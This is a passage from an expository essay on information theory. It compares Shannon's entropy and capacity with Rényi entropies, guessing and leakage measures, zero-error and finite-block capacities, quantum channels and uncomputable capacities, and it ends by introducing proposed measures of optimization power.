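Practical compression arrived much sooner, since Huffman's code came only four years after Shannon's paper, but that code needs a separate codeword for every possible block. Arithmetic coding, which Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco made practical in 1976, needs no table of codewords because it encodes the whole message as a single number. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each symbol, keeps a fraction of the current interval equal to that symbol's probability. The final interval's length equals the message's probability, so specifying a number inside it takes fewer than two binary digits more than the message's surprisal. For 10,000 tosses of the coin that lands heads one time in ten, the average is therefore below 4,692 digits.

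Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv's methods, published in 1977 and 1978, work even when the probabilities are unknown. The 1977 version replaces a string of symbols with a pointer to an earlier occurrence. If the encoder can look back over n symbols, a pointer takes about log₂ n digits. A typical string of k symbols has a probability of about 2^(−kH), so it has probably occurred within that distance if k is no more than about (log₂ n)/H. Each pointer therefore replaces about (log₂ n)/H symbols, at about H digits per symbol. Programs such as gzip use a version of this method.

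Better compression now comes mostly from better prediction, since an arithmetic coder can use a new set of probabilities for every symbol. In 2025 Ming Li and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that their program LMCompress, which takes its predictions from large neural networks, made image files about half the size of those from JPEG XL and sound files about half the size of those from FLAC, both lossless formats. The receiver needs the same network, and running it takes far more computation than older methods do.

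### Before and after the codes

Practical codes near capacity cannot explain the first professional group, the measurements of English and television, Wiesner's remark or the sales of the book, all of which came earlier. Pierce describes another early effect, a practical use of the converse that needed no new code. He writes that the theory, like the laws of thermodynamics, separated what was possible from what was not, and that inventors stopped proposing the communication equivalent of perpetual motion machines. Routine operation within 1 dB of the limit came only after 1993, as did the adoption of the new codes in standards for phones, satellites and Ethernet.

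The later successes still matter to the justification because the theorem did not rule out the cutoff rate being a permanent barrier. If it had been, capacity would have remained a correct limit that no real machine could approach, and engineers might have treated the cutoff rate as the more important number. Forney proved in 1966 that codes whose decoding effort grew manageably could work at any rate below capacity, but his proof did not produce a practical code near the limit.

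The channel coding theorem was only a partial guide to when engineers should stop looking for better codes. In 1971 it showed that there was still a lot to gain, since even the NASA code of the later 1970s was 2.5 dB short of the limit, but it did not guarantee that anyone could build a decoder to achieve that gain. By 2006 Costello and Forney could conclude that little improvement in performance remained on memoryless channels, although research continued on complexity and on networks with many users. For text compression, the limit itself is not known precisely. Pierce observes that the probabilities of English do not exist in any precise sense, and Shannon's experiment put the entropy only somewhere between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. A compressor that reaches 1 bit per character might therefore be close to the limit or still be using far more digits than necessary.

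## Does coding single out Shannon's formulas?

A text compressor that reaches 1 bit per character does so only on average. It may still turn an unusual page into a very long file, because long codewords hardly raise the average if they are rare enough. A device that holds the compressor's output in a small buffer loses data whenever the buffer overflows. Its designer may therefore prefer a code with a slightly higher average length and fewer extreme lengths, and the limit for that goal is not the entropy.

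### A penalty for long codewords

In 1965 the mathematician L. L. Campbell proved a coding theorem that suits this case. He replaced the average length of a codeword with the cost

(1/t) log₂ Σ p × 2^(t × length),

where a larger t penalizes long codewords more heavily. With t = 1, each extra digit doubles a codeword's contribution to the sum. The logarithm converts the result back into digits, so if all codewords have the same length, the cost equals that length. As t approaches zero, the cost approaches the ordinary average.

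The cost also limits the risk of overflow. A positive quantity is at least k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the probability that a codeword is at least b digits longer than the cost is at most 2^(−tb). With t = 1, the probability that a codeword is ten or more digits longer is at most 1 in 1,024.

The lowest cost that any decodable code can have is the Rényi entropy of order α = 1/(1+t). This belongs to the family of measures that the axioms admit if the staging condition covers only independent events. To prove the limit, let S = Σ p^α and q = p^α/S, so that the values of q add up to 1. Substituting for p gives

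Σ p × 2^(t × length) = S^(1+t) × Σ q × (2^(−length)/q)^(−t).

The function x^(−t) is convex, so its average is at least its value at the average of x. The average of x is Σ 2^(−length), which is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, so the last sum is at least 1. The cost is therefore at least ((1+t)/t) log₂ S, which is the Rényi entropy.

For Shannon's source with four letters of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, setting t = 1 gives order 1/2 and a limit of

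2 log₂(√(1/2) + √(1/4) + √(1/8) + √(1/8)) = 1.87 bits,

compared with 1.75 for the average length. The code 0, 10, 110, 111, which is perfect by the average, has a cost of 2, no better than using two digits for every letter. The ideal lengths are now about 1.44, 1.94, 2.44 and 2.44. They are the lengths that Shannon's theory would recommend if the rare letters were more common than they really are. Encoding long blocks again makes the effect of rounding negligible, so the encoder can come as close to 1.87 as desired.

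Researchers still use Campbell's cost. *Communication Complexity of Exact Sampling under Rényi Information* (Hill, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) applies it to a sender who helps a receiver generate a random sample from a given distribution. The paper's lower bound grows approximately as a Rényi divergence, which generalizes relative entropy as Rényi entropy generalizes Shannon entropy.

### Entropy as the answer to a coding problem

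Campbell wrote in *Definition of Entropy by Means of a Coding Problem* (1966) that axiomatic characterizations of entropy have "little apparent connection with the coding theorems". He proposed starting from a code instead. He gave a codeword of n digits a cost φ(n), where φ is any continuous increasing function, and averaged the cost over the source's symbols. He then took the single length whose cost equals that average, and defined the generalized entropy as the smallest value this length can have when the codeword lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality and need not be whole numbers.

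He then added two conditions. When m symbols are equally likely, the answer must be log₂ m, because it would be unnatural for the best code to give them unequal lengths. And if an encoder puts the codewords of two independent sources side by side, the mean length of the result must be the sum of the two mean lengths. Only linear and exponential cost functions meet the second condition. The linear ones lead to Shannon's entropy and the exponential ones to the other Rényi entropies.

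So even a definition that starts from coding allows the whole family, and singling out Shannon's entropy also requires deciding to give every digit equal weight.

As t grows without limit, only the longest codeword matters, and the best possible value is log₂ m, the number of digits per symbol needed by a fixed-length code that never fails. At the other extreme, t = −1, long codewords count for very little. The best code makes the most probable symbol's codeword as short as possible and lets all the others grow without limit. If that symbol has probability p, the value approaches log₂(1/p). This is the min-entropy, the Rényi entropy of infinite order, which also measures how hard the symbol is to guess in one try.

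### Guessing

An attacker who tries secret keys one at a time does best to start with the most probable. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, asked whether the key's entropy H determines how many guesses this takes. He proved that the average number of guesses is at least 2^H/4 + 1 if H is at least 2 bits. The bound holds because a geometric distribution, in which each value is a fixed fraction as probable as the one before, has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same average number of guesses.

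But a low entropy does not guarantee few guesses. Suppose a lock still has its factory code with probability 99.8%, and otherwise has one of 999,999 other codes, all equally likely. The entropy is only 0.06 bits, but the average number of guesses is 1,001, because the rare exceptions take about half a million guesses on average. Massey used distributions like this to show that entropy sets no useful upper limit on the average number of guesses.

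The right measure for long blocks is the Rényi entropy of order 1/2, written R here. Arıkan (1996) proved in *An inequality on guessing and its application to sequential decoding* that the average number of guesses among M possible values is at least 2^R/(1 + ln M). The average is also at most 2^R, because every value guessed before x is at least as probable as x. The position of x in the order is therefore at most the sum of √(p(x′)/p(x)) over all values x′, and averaging this sum over x gives (Σ √p)², which is 2^R.

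For 10,000 tosses of the coin that lands heads one time in ten, the average number of guesses is between 2^6767 and 2^6781. About half the time, fewer than 2^4690 guesses are enough, as Shannon's entropy would suggest. The average is much larger because sequences with about 25% heads, although extremely rare, come so late in the guessing order that they account for most of it.

The cutoff rate of sequential decoding has the same origin, since the decoder searches for the right path by trying candidates. On the channel that flips 11% of bits, the capacity is 1 minus the Shannon entropy of the flips, which is 0.50, and the cutoff rate is 1 minus their Rényi entropy of order 1/2, which is 0.30.

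The four-letter source therefore has at least four different measures, each with its own task:

| Task | Measure | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length coding with no errors | log₂ of the number of possible symbols (order 0) | 2.00 |
| Coding with an exponential penalty, t = 1; guessing long blocks by successive tries | Rényi entropy of order 1/2 | 1.87 |
| Coding with the shortest average length | Shannon entropy (order 1) | 1.75 |
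| Guessing correctly in one try | Min-entropy (infinite order) | 1.00 |

### Two programs with nearly the same leak

The choice between these measures matters in computer security. Many programs cannot avoid revealing something about a secret. A password checker, for instance, reveals that a rejected guess was wrong. Researchers had mostly measured such leaks by the mutual information between the secret and the program's output. In 2009 Geoffrey Smith argued in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that mutual information gives poor guarantees against an attacker who gets one guess.

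He compared two programs, shown here for a secret number of 64 binary digits, with all values equally likely. The all-or-nothing program outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The partial program always outputs the last nine digits. Since neither program involves any randomness, the mutual information is just the entropy of the output. For the all-or-nothing program this is

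7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 1/8 × 64 = 8.17 bits,

and for the partial program it is 9 bits. By this measure the partial program is slightly worse. Yet an attacker who sees the output of the all-or-nothing program can name the secret with a probability just above 1/8. With the partial program, 55 digits remain unknown, and a guess succeeds once in 2^55 tries.

Fano's inequality, which was enough to prove the converse for noisy channels, doesn't help much here. The version Smith used implies that the attacker fails at least 86% of the time with the all-or-nothing program. The true figure is 87.5%, so the inequality can't be much stronger in general. For the partial program, it guarantees only that the attacker fails at least 84% of the time, although the attacker almost always fails.

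Smith proposed defining leakage directly from the guarantee a defender wants. He measures it as the drop in min-entropy, which equals the logarithm of the factor by which seeing the output raises the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. For a deterministic program with equally likely secrets, this is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. By this measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61 bits and the partial program still leaks 9.

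The definition is based directly on the attacker's success, so it needs no coding theorem to connect the two, but it considers only a single guess. Smith pointed out that a program that always reveals all but the last three digits also leaks 61 bits. An attacker with eight guesses will certainly find the secret with that program, but usually not with the all-or-nothing one. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be more dangerous, since the attacker can wait until the output reveals the secret. Smith doubted that a single number could capture such differences.

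### Measures built on the attacker's success

Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, reported that several researchers had developed the theory further. A designer may not know whether the attacker wants the whole secret, its first digit or something only loosely related to it. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, therefore considered every quantity that depends on the secret, possibly with some added randomness. Their maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the output can increase the probability that the best guess about any such quantity is correct.

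This definition involves infinitely many possible targets, but it has a short formula, which *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (2020) states as

log₂ Σ max P(y|x),

where the sum runs over the outputs y and the maximum over the possible secrets x. The proof has two halves, like that of a coding theorem. For any target, the joint probability of a particular answer and output y is at most the probability of the answer times the largest P(y|x). Adding these up over the outputs shows that no attacker can gain more than the formula allows. To show that some attacker can gain that much, divide each secret into small pieces, all equally probable, and suppose the attacker wants to know which piece is the true one.

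For the channel that flips 11% of bits, the formula gives log₂(0.89 + 0.89), or 0.83 bits per use, while the capacity is 0.5. If someone sends 1,000 fair coin tosses over it without coding, an eavesdropper's chance of guessing them all rises from 2^(−1000) to about 2^(−168), a factor of about 2^832, or 832 bits. Capacity would be the wrong limit here because it applies to guesses that are nearly always right, and the eavesdropper still has almost no chance of guessing every toss.

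Other measures cover other attackers. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) allows many kinds of reward for the attacker and discusses pointwise maximal leakage, a measure for single outputs. This measure separates the programs that Smith's could not. The all-or-nothing program leaks 64 bits when it reveals the secret and 0.19 bits when it doesn't, while the program that hides the last three digits leaks 61 bits every time. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) instead uses the factor by which the output reduces the number of guesses. This research also uses axioms, which *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) proposes for measures based on an attacker's gain.

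### What remains special about Shannon's entropy

A defender of Shannon can answer that cost is normally linear in codeword length. Storage and transmission time have a roughly constant price per digit, and someone who sends thousands of messages pays for their total length. By the law of large numbers, that total is close to the number of messages times the average length, so occasional long codewords matter only to users with small buffers or urgent messages.

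The rival measures also agree with Shannon's in long blocks if we can ignore rare events. All the Rényi entropies are equal when the outcomes are equally likely, and typical sequences are almost equally likely. If we leave out the atypical sequences, the Rényi entropy of every order is about nH bits for a block of n symbols. This is why, in the earlier example of 10,000 tosses, accepting a 1% chance of failure roughly halved the length of a fixed-length code. *On the Smooth Rényi Entropy and Variable-Length Source Coding Allowing Errors* (2015) describes "smooth" Rényi entropies, which allow a small probability of failure in this way.

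This is probably the best reason to treat Shannon's entropy as the standard measure for communication, but it is a poor reason to use it in security, where the defender worries about the events the argument leaves out.

Shannon's measures are also easier to combine. Mutual information has several equivalent expressions in terms of entropy and relative entropy. Csiszár notes that the corresponding expressions for other Rényi orders are not equivalent, and that only one of them has a demonstrated operational meaning, although several have the same maximum over input distributions. Smith's leakage is also hard to combine. Asking whether a 64-bit secret equals a given number leaks 1 bit by his measure, and so does asking whether it is at most that number, since each question has two answers. But 64 well-chosen "at most" questions are enough to find the secret, while 64 "equals" questions almost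 never are. Mutual information differs after a single question, since it is 1 bit for a comparison that splits the possibilities in half and almost zero for a test of equality.

Finally, Shannon's formula recurs in tasks other than compression, such as rewarding honest forecasts and, as a later section explains, betting. This is good evidence that it is useful, but the tasks are not entirely independent, because they all involve averaging a logarithm of probabilities. Rényi's measures recur too, and Csiszár lists their uses in random search, exponential code lengths, cutoff rates and privacy amplification, a technique in cryptography. In *Measuring information beyond communication theory*, Aczél (1984) predicted that most generalized entropies would be "completely useless", but considered Rényi's good candidates for wide use because of their connections with search and code lengths.

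### When a justification carries over

A coding theorem can support the use of entropy for another task if a further theorem connects the two. Massey's inequality is one such theorem. It shows that a secret with 55 bits of entropy takes at least 2^53 guesses on average, but that much entropy does not guarantee that the first guess will probably fail. Zero mutual information between the secret and the output gives a complete guarantee, because the output is then independent of the secret and no attacker gains anything from it, whatever the attacker's goal.

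Without such a theorem, a number of bits that is correct for one task may be badly wrong for another. The all-or-nothing program leaves almost 56 bits of uncertainty on average, which is the right figure for storing what the output does not reveal about many such secrets. But it overstates how safe a secret is from guessing, since one guess in eight succeeds.

Even a property that seems obvious may suit only some uses of entropy. In communication, adding a symbol that never occurs should not change the entropy, because the symbol requires no extra digits. Aczél notes that economists also use the formula to measure equality, with each group's share of total wealth in place of a probability. Adding a group that owns nothing also leaves this measure unchanged, although the society has become less equal.

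## What happens when the formula and the achievable rate differ

For memoryless channels, long blocks and a small chance of error, the maximum mutual information equals the best achievable rate, so either can define capacity. Under other conditions the two can differ. Someone who defines capacity by the formula should then say that senders cannot always reach a channel's capacity, or that they can sometimes exceed it, while someone who defines it as the best achievable rate should say that the formula is wrong for that case and look for another.

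### No errors allowed

Shannon (1956), in *The Zero Error Capacity of a Noisy Channel*, asked how fast a sender can transmit if the receiver must never make a mistake, and called this limit the zero-error capacity. In the same paper he described ordinary capacity operationally, although he had defined it by the formula in 1948.

The channel that flips 11% of bits has an ordinary capacity of 0.5 but a zero-error capacity of 0, because noise can turn any codeword into any other. The zero-error capacity would still be 0 if the channel flipped only one bit in a billion, because it depends only on which inputs the receiver might confuse.

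Shannon's most famous example is a channel with five symbols, 0 to 4, arranged in a circle. The receiver gets either the symbol sent or the next one round the circle, which we assume are equally likely. If the sender uses all five symbols equally often, the output has an entropy of log₂ 5 bits, of which the noise contributes 1 bit. The ordinary capacity is therefore log₂(5/2), or about 1.32 bits per use.

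To avoid all errors, the sender can use only symbols that never produce the same output, such as 0 and 2. No three symbols meet this condition, so a single use carries 1 bit. With two uses, repeating the same method gives four codewords, but Shannon found a code with five:

| Codeword | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 12 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 24 | 2 or 3 | 4 or 0 |
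| 31 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 |
| 43 | 4 or 0 | 3 or 4 |

Every pair of codewords has at least one column where the two share no output, so the receiver can always tell them apart. The rate is half of log₂ 5, or log₂ √5, which is about 1.16 bits per use.

Shannon could prove only that the zero-error capacity of this channel lies between 1.16 and 1.32 bits per symbol. László Lovász proved in 1979 that it is 1.16, using a geometric upper bound that doesn't involve entropy or mutual information. His proof uses an umbrella with five ribs of length 1, one for each symbol, opened until the ribs of any two symbols that the receiver cannot confuse are at right angles. The projection of each rib onto the handle then has a squared length of 1/√5. A codeword of length n corresponds to a product of n ribs, which is a unit vector in a space with more dimensions, and its projection onto the product of n handles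 has a squared length of (1/√5)ⁿ. Any two codewords in an error-free code are at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared projections of perpendicular unit vectors onto a single line add up to at most 1, so there are at most (√5)ⁿ codewords, and the capacity is at most log₂ √5 ≈ 1.16.

The exact limit for seven symbols in a circle is unknown. Tandon (2026), in *Strengthening Recursive Constructions for Zero-Error Shannon Capacity*, places it between log₂ 3.25883 and log₂ 3.31767, or 1.704 and 1.730 bits. The best code from before 2026 has 367 codewords of length five. Pairing these gives 134,689 codewords of length ten, and in July 2026 four researchers working with a large language model found a code of the same length with 64 more. Others soon turned their method into a recursive procedure, and Tandon's code has length 500. These improvements have closed less than 2% of the gap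 between the bounds. Buys, Polak and Zuiddam (2026), in *Lean-verified lower bounds for the Shannon capacity of odd cycles*, verified some of the new codes with proof-checking software and note that the problem is open for every odd number of symbols from seven upwards.

Shannon showed that feedback, in which the receiver reports back which symbol arrived, can raise the zero-error capacity of a memoryless channel, although it does not raise the ordinary capacity. On the five-symbol channel, the sender divides the possible messages into five equal groups, one for each symbol, and transmits the symbol for the group that contains the right message. Only two inputs could have produced the output, so the receiver can rule out three groups. The sender then divides the remaining messages in the same way. Each use leaves two fifths of the messages and therefore carries log₂(5/2) ≈ 1.32 bits, and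 a short error-free code can distinguish the last few messages. The zero-error capacity with feedback is thus 1.32 bits per use, the same as the ordinary capacity.

Shannon also considered a sender who can choose between two channels for each symbol. If error-free codes can transmit the equivalent of A distinguishable symbols per use of one channel and B per use of the other, the sender can achieve at least A + B. Shannon conjectured that A + B is also the limit, but *The Shannon capacity of graph powers* (2025) cites Noga Alon's proof that the limit can be much larger. When A and B are instead calculated from ordinary capacity, the limit is exactly A + B.

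Zero-error capacity is good evidence that a task can define a quantity without a formula, since mathematicians have spent seventy years looking for its value on simple channels. But it has been much less useful than ordinary capacity, because it is hard to calculate and depends on whether confusing two inputs is impossible or just very rare, which engineers can't establish by measurement. Mathematicians often call zero-error capacity "Shannon capacity", the name engineers generally use for ordinary capacity.

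### Short blocks

Real senders also cannot wait for infinitely long blocks. In 2010 Yury Polyanskiy, Vincent Poor and Sergio Verdú showed that the best rate for n uses of a channel and an error probability of ε is approximately

C − √(V/n) × Q⁻¹(ε) + (log₂ n)/(2n).

V, the channel's dispersion, measures how much the information varies from one use to the next. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than Q⁻¹(ε) standard deviations with probability ε. The last term is a small correction for channels such as the flipping channel.

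On the channel that flips 11% of bits, each bit that arrives intact contributes log₂(2 × 0.89), or 0.83 bits, of evidence for the true codeword. Each flipped bit contributes log₂(2 × 0.11), or −2.18 bits. The average per use is the capacity, 0.5 bits, and the variance is V, about 0.89. Over 1,000 uses, the total evidence averages 500 bits with a standard deviation of about 30. To fail in only one block out of 1,000, the sender must allow for a total 3.09 standard deviations, or 92 bits, below average. The correction term adds back 5 bits, so the sender can transmit 413 bits, a rate of about 0.41 bits per use.

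The same calculation gives these rates for other block lengths and for a stricter limit on errors:

| Uses per block | Rate, one failure in 1,000 | Rate, one failure in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.413 | 0.363 |
| 10,000 | 0.472 | 0.456 |
| 100,000 | 0.491 | 0.486 |

The main loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the distance to capacity takes about four times as many channel uses. Reaching 90% of capacity with one failure in 1,000 takes blocks of about 3,200 uses.

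With short blocks, the achievable rate can exceed capacity. A sender who accepts failure in nine blocks out of ten can transmit at a rate of about 0.54 over 1,000 uses of the channel. In the limit of long blocks, that tolerance for failure would not raise the achievable rate.

These results complicate a simple version of the view that the task defines the concept. A designer of short control messages for mobile phones needs the rate for short blocks more than the capacity, and that rate has a clear operational definition. Yet researchers reserve the word "capacity" for the limit as blocks grow longer. Leditzky describes approximations for finite blocks as refinements of the optimal rates in coding theorems, useful when a source or channel can be used only a limited number of times. The task that defines capacity is therefore idealized and may differ from the one a user faces.

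### Channels without stable statistics

Mutual information is an average, so it can exceed the achievable rate when a channel's behavior does not average out over time. Suppose a fair coin toss before the first use determines how a channel behaves from then on. If the coin lands heads, the channel delivers every bit correctly, and if it lands tails, the channel outputs only random bits. The mutual information approaches half a bit per use, the average of the two cases. But no sender can transmit reliably at any positive rate, because there is a one-half chance that nothing gets through.

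Half a bit per use is the wrong rate for any error tolerance. A sender who accepts failure slightly more than half the time can transmit 1 bit per use by assuming that the coin landed heads, but the achievable rate is 0 if the tolerance is even slightly below half.

In 1994 Verdú and Te Sun Han found a formula that gives the right answer for essentially any channel. It uses the information density of a whole block, which is the total evidence from the last section,

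i = log₂(P(y|x)/P(y)),

where x is the input block and y is the output block. Mutual information is the average of i. Verdú and Han replaced this average with the largest number α such that the probability of i/n being below α by any fixed amount shrinks to zero as n grows. The capacity is the highest value of α that the sender can get by choosing the distribution of inputs.

The proof compares the information density with log₂ M, where M is the number of messages. For any positive b, some code has an error probability of at most

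P(i ≤ log₂ M + b) + 2^(−b),

a result that goes back to Feinstein. Verdú and Han supplied a matching converse. Every code has an error probability of at least

P(i ≤ log₂ M − b) − 2^(−b),

where the inputs are now the codewords, all equally likely. If b grows with n but stays small compared with it, the two bounds together determine the capacity. A receiver therefore makes an error roughly when the block happens to carry less information than the message needs.

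For the coin channel, i/n is close to 1 with probability 1/2 and close to 0 otherwise, so the largest number it almost never falls below is 0. On a memoryless channel with independent inputs, the law of large numbers keeps i/n close to its average, so the new formula gives the same capacity as the old one.

When the formula gave half a bit and the best codes achieved a rate of zero, researchers kept the task and changed the formula. This is the best evidence in the section for the view that the task comes first. But they did not have to start again, because Verdú and Han's formula uses the same quantity as Shannon's and replaces only the average.

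A slight change to the channel can also make the average the right answer again. *Memory effects can make the transmission capability of a communication channel uncomputable* (Elkouss and Pérez-García, 2016) describes a channel like the one with the coin, but with an added input symbol that returns it to its starting state. The sender can use this symbol to get a fresh toss after every long run of bits. With a code that spans many runs, about half of the runs get through, and the capacity is half a bit per use.

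### Where separate coding stops being optimal

The theorem that lets an engineer design source and channel coding separately also depends on long blocks, stable statistics and a single sender. With short blocks, each stage loses some performance, and a combined code can often do better.

With several senders, the loss can remain however long the blocks are. In 1980 Thomas Cover, Abbas El Gamal and Masoud Salehi gave an example with two senders who each observe one bit. The pairs 00, 01 and 11 are equally likely, and 10 never occurs, so the pair's entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Both senders transmit at once over a noiseless channel whose output is the sum of their inputs. If each sender transmits the observed bit, the receiver gets 0, 1 or 2 and can always identify the pair.

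Separate coding fails here. If the senders first compress their observations as far as possible, they remove the correlation between the two bits, which happened to suit the channel, and then choose their channel inputs independently. The sum of two independent bits has an entropy of at most 1.5 bits, less than the 1.58 they need.

Sridhar Vembu, Verdú and Yossef Steinberg showed in 1995 that even with a single sender, separate source and channel coding can do worse than joint coding if the statistics change over time. For example, suppose time is divided into phases, each twice as long as the last. In odd-numbered phases the source emits fair coin tosses and the channel is perfect. In even-numbered phases the source emits only zeros and the channel outputs only noise. Sending each symbol directly works because the noise destroys only the zeros, which the receiver already knows.

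The channel can carry the source's messages, although comparing their separately calculated rates would suggest that it cannot. A designer who looks only at the source must allow for two thirds of a bit per symbol, the average at the end of an odd phase, while one who looks only at the channel can count on just one third, the average at the end of an even phase.

Each figure is still the correct answer to its own coding problem, but the comparison between them fails. That comparison was the reason for treating bits as a common unit. Justifying it takes a further theorem, with its own assumptions, in addition to the coding theorems for compression and transmission.

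### Quantum compression

In quantum physics, the formula came long before the coding theorem. John von Neumann introduced his entropy in 1927,

S(ρ) = −tr(ρ log₂ ρ),

where ρ is the density matrix, which determines the probabilities of all measurement results, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The eigenvalues of ρ are non-negative and add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities, and S is their Shannon entropy. Benjamin Schumacher proved only in 1995 that this is the limit of compression for quantum sources.

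Suppose a source emits photons polarized either vertically or at 45 degrees, with equal probability. A record of its choices has a Shannon entropy of 1 bit per photon. The source's density matrix ρ has eigenvalues of 0.854 and 0.146, so its von Neumann entropy S(ρ) is 0.60. A qubit is a quantum system with two perfectly distinguishable states, such as the polarization of one photon. According to Schumacher's theorem, storing a long sequence of these photons and recovering them almost perfectly takes about 0.60 qubits per photon, and no encoder can do it with fewer. Nielsen states the general result for n systems, each with d distinguishable states, as compression from n log d qubits to nS(ρ).

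The method resembles compression with typical sequences. Almost all the probability of a long sequence lies in a subspace with about 2^(nS) dimensions, and the encoder keeps only that subspace. The limit can be lower than 1 because, as Leditzky explains, a receiver cannot perfectly distinguish quantum signals. The encoder has to preserve only the photons. The limit for a record of which polarization the source chose is still 1 bit per photon.

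Physicists used von Neumann entropy for 68 years before it had a compression theorem. They had other reasons to accept it, since von Neumann had derived it from thermodynamics. This history counts against the claim that a measure needs a coding theorem to be legitimate. But nobody could know before Schumacher's proof that the formula gives the number of qubits needed to store a source.

Short and Wehner (2009), in *Entropy in general physical theories*, defined an entropy for any physical theory that has states and measurements. It equals Shannon's entropy in classical physics and von Neumann's in quantum physics. To prove a coding theorem, they also had to define the size of a system and decide which encoding and decoding operations to allow. Their theorem covers only some theories.

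Axioms can also fail in this general setting. In "box world", a hypothetical theory with stronger correlations than quantum physics permits, one of Short and Wehner's measures of conditional entropy can increase when someone gains access to more information. They also proved that no measure of conditional entropy that is zero when no uncertainty remains, and positive otherwise, can satisfy the chain rule there. The chain rule is a form of the staging condition in Shannon's axioms, so neither his axioms nor his coding theorem carries over to every conceivable physical theory.

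### Quantum channels

A classical memoryless channel has the same maximum mutual information per use however many uses we consider together. Quantum channels can lack this property because a sender can entangle the inputs of several uses, correlating them in ways that have no classical counterpart. For ordinary bits sent over a quantum channel, a one-use formula gives the best rate without such entanglement. Matthew Hastings proved in 2009 that entanglement sometimes allows a higher rate, so the one-use formula can be too low. His proof uses random choices, as Shannon's did, and does not construct a specific channel.

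A similar problem arises when people want to send quantum states. The one-use formula is then the maximum coherent information, which is the entropy of the output minus the entropy of what leaks into the environment. Bhattacharyya, Mehta and Zhao (2026), in *On the undecidability of quantum channel capacities*, give the quantum capacity as a limit,

Q = lim (1/n) × Q⁽¹⁾(n uses),

where Q⁽¹⁾ is the maximum coherent information when we treat n uses as a single large channel. They cite a 2015 proof by Toby Cubitt and colleagues that for every n there is a channel for which n uses are not enough to reach Q. Nobody knows whether there is a single channel for which no finite number of uses is enough.

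Here too, researchers define capacity by the achievable rate. They call Q the "quantum capacity" and give the formula a qualified name, such as Bhattacharyya and colleagues' "one-shot quantum capacity". The limit that gives Q is less satisfying than Shannon's formula, because it replaces a search over all codes with a maximization over inputs to arbitrarily many uses of the channel.

A capacity defined by a task may also not capture everything a channel is good for. In 2008 Graeme Smith and Jon Yard found two channels that each have zero quantum capacity but have positive quantum capacity when used together. One loses half the photons at random. No code can send quantum states over it reliably, because anyone who collected the lost photons could recover the same states, and quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state. The other can carry secret classical bits but not quantum states.

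In classical information theory, a channel with zero capacity is useless for sending messages, and the capacities of independent memoryless channels add up, so capacity can measure a channel's value regardless of which other channels are available. Quantum capacity has an equally operational definition, but a channel's quantum capacity does not determine how much the channel contributes when used together with another.

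### Capacities that no algorithm can compute

For memoryless classical channels, a standard algorithm calculates the capacity to any desired accuracy. Elkouss and Pérez-García proved that no algorithm can calculate the capacity of every channel with memory, even to within 1/5 of a bit. Their result holds even for channels with only ten input symbols, two output symbols and 62 memory states.

Each input to these channels has a control symbol and a data bit. The control symbol makes a machine inside the channel move between states at random, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. When the machine is in an accepting state, the channel delivers the data bit perfectly, and otherwise it outputs a random bit. The sender can also freeze the machine in its current state or reset it.

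The capacity then equals the highest probability with which any sequence of control symbols can bring the machine into an accepting state. Mathematicians had already shown that no algorithm can calculate or even approximate such probabilities in general. Elkouss and Pérez-García used this result to construct a family of channels that each have a capacity of either 1 or at most 1/2, and no algorithm can determine which for every channel in the family.

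For these channels, the capacity equals the limit of the mutual information per use, so the formula and the task agree, but engineers can no longer use the formula to calculate the capacity. Capacity still has a definite meaning, which supports the view that the task defines it. Its practical value is more doubtful, since an engineer may be unable to find out how much room for improvement remains.

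The proof requires a channel with memory, so it does not apply to the zero-error capacity of memoryless channels. It is still not known whether any algorithm can compute that capacity.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues obtained two results about quantum channels in 2026. For a channel described by a quantum circuit, it is at least as hard to tell whether the quantum capacity is at least 3/4 or at most 1/4 as to solve any problem whose proposed solutions a quantum computer can efficiently check. This is true even of channels for which the one-use formula is exact, so a simple formula does not guarantee an easy calculation. (A circuit can describe a very large channel briefly, which makes the problem harder than it would be with a full description.)

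The paper also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether the number of classical messages that can be sent without error in a single use of a channel reaches a given value. This result applies when the sender and receiver share a restricted kind of entanglement in advance and may make only certain measurements. Nobody yet knows whether the ordinary quantum capacity is uncomputable too. The paper conjectures that even distinguishing a capacity of 3/4 from one of 1/4 is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do.

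## Proposed measures of optimization

People who want to measure optimization have several formulas but no agreed task to check them against. Researchers could check formulas for capacity against the task of sending messages reliably, and look for a better formula when one gave the wrong answer. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) recall that information was a vague idea until Shannon gave it standard measures with clear operational meanings, and ask whether optimization could have a similar measure, in bits.

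The setup has a set of possible outcomes, actions that each give the outcomes some probabilities, and a default distribution, which is the probabilities of the outcomes if nobody acts. Preferences can be an ordering, which only ranks the outcomes, or a utility function, which gives each outcome a number and so also shows how much better one is than another.

### Yudkowsky's bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, proposed the original measure in two posts from 2008, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and take minus the logarithm. The second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits, and the best scores 3. If the outcomes are not equally likely, the default distribution replaces the counting:

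optimization power of x = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x).

One proposed measure scores a result by the surprisal of doing at least that well by default. If the chance of doing at least that well by default is one in a million, the score is about 20 bits. An action with uncertain results gets the average score of its outcomes.

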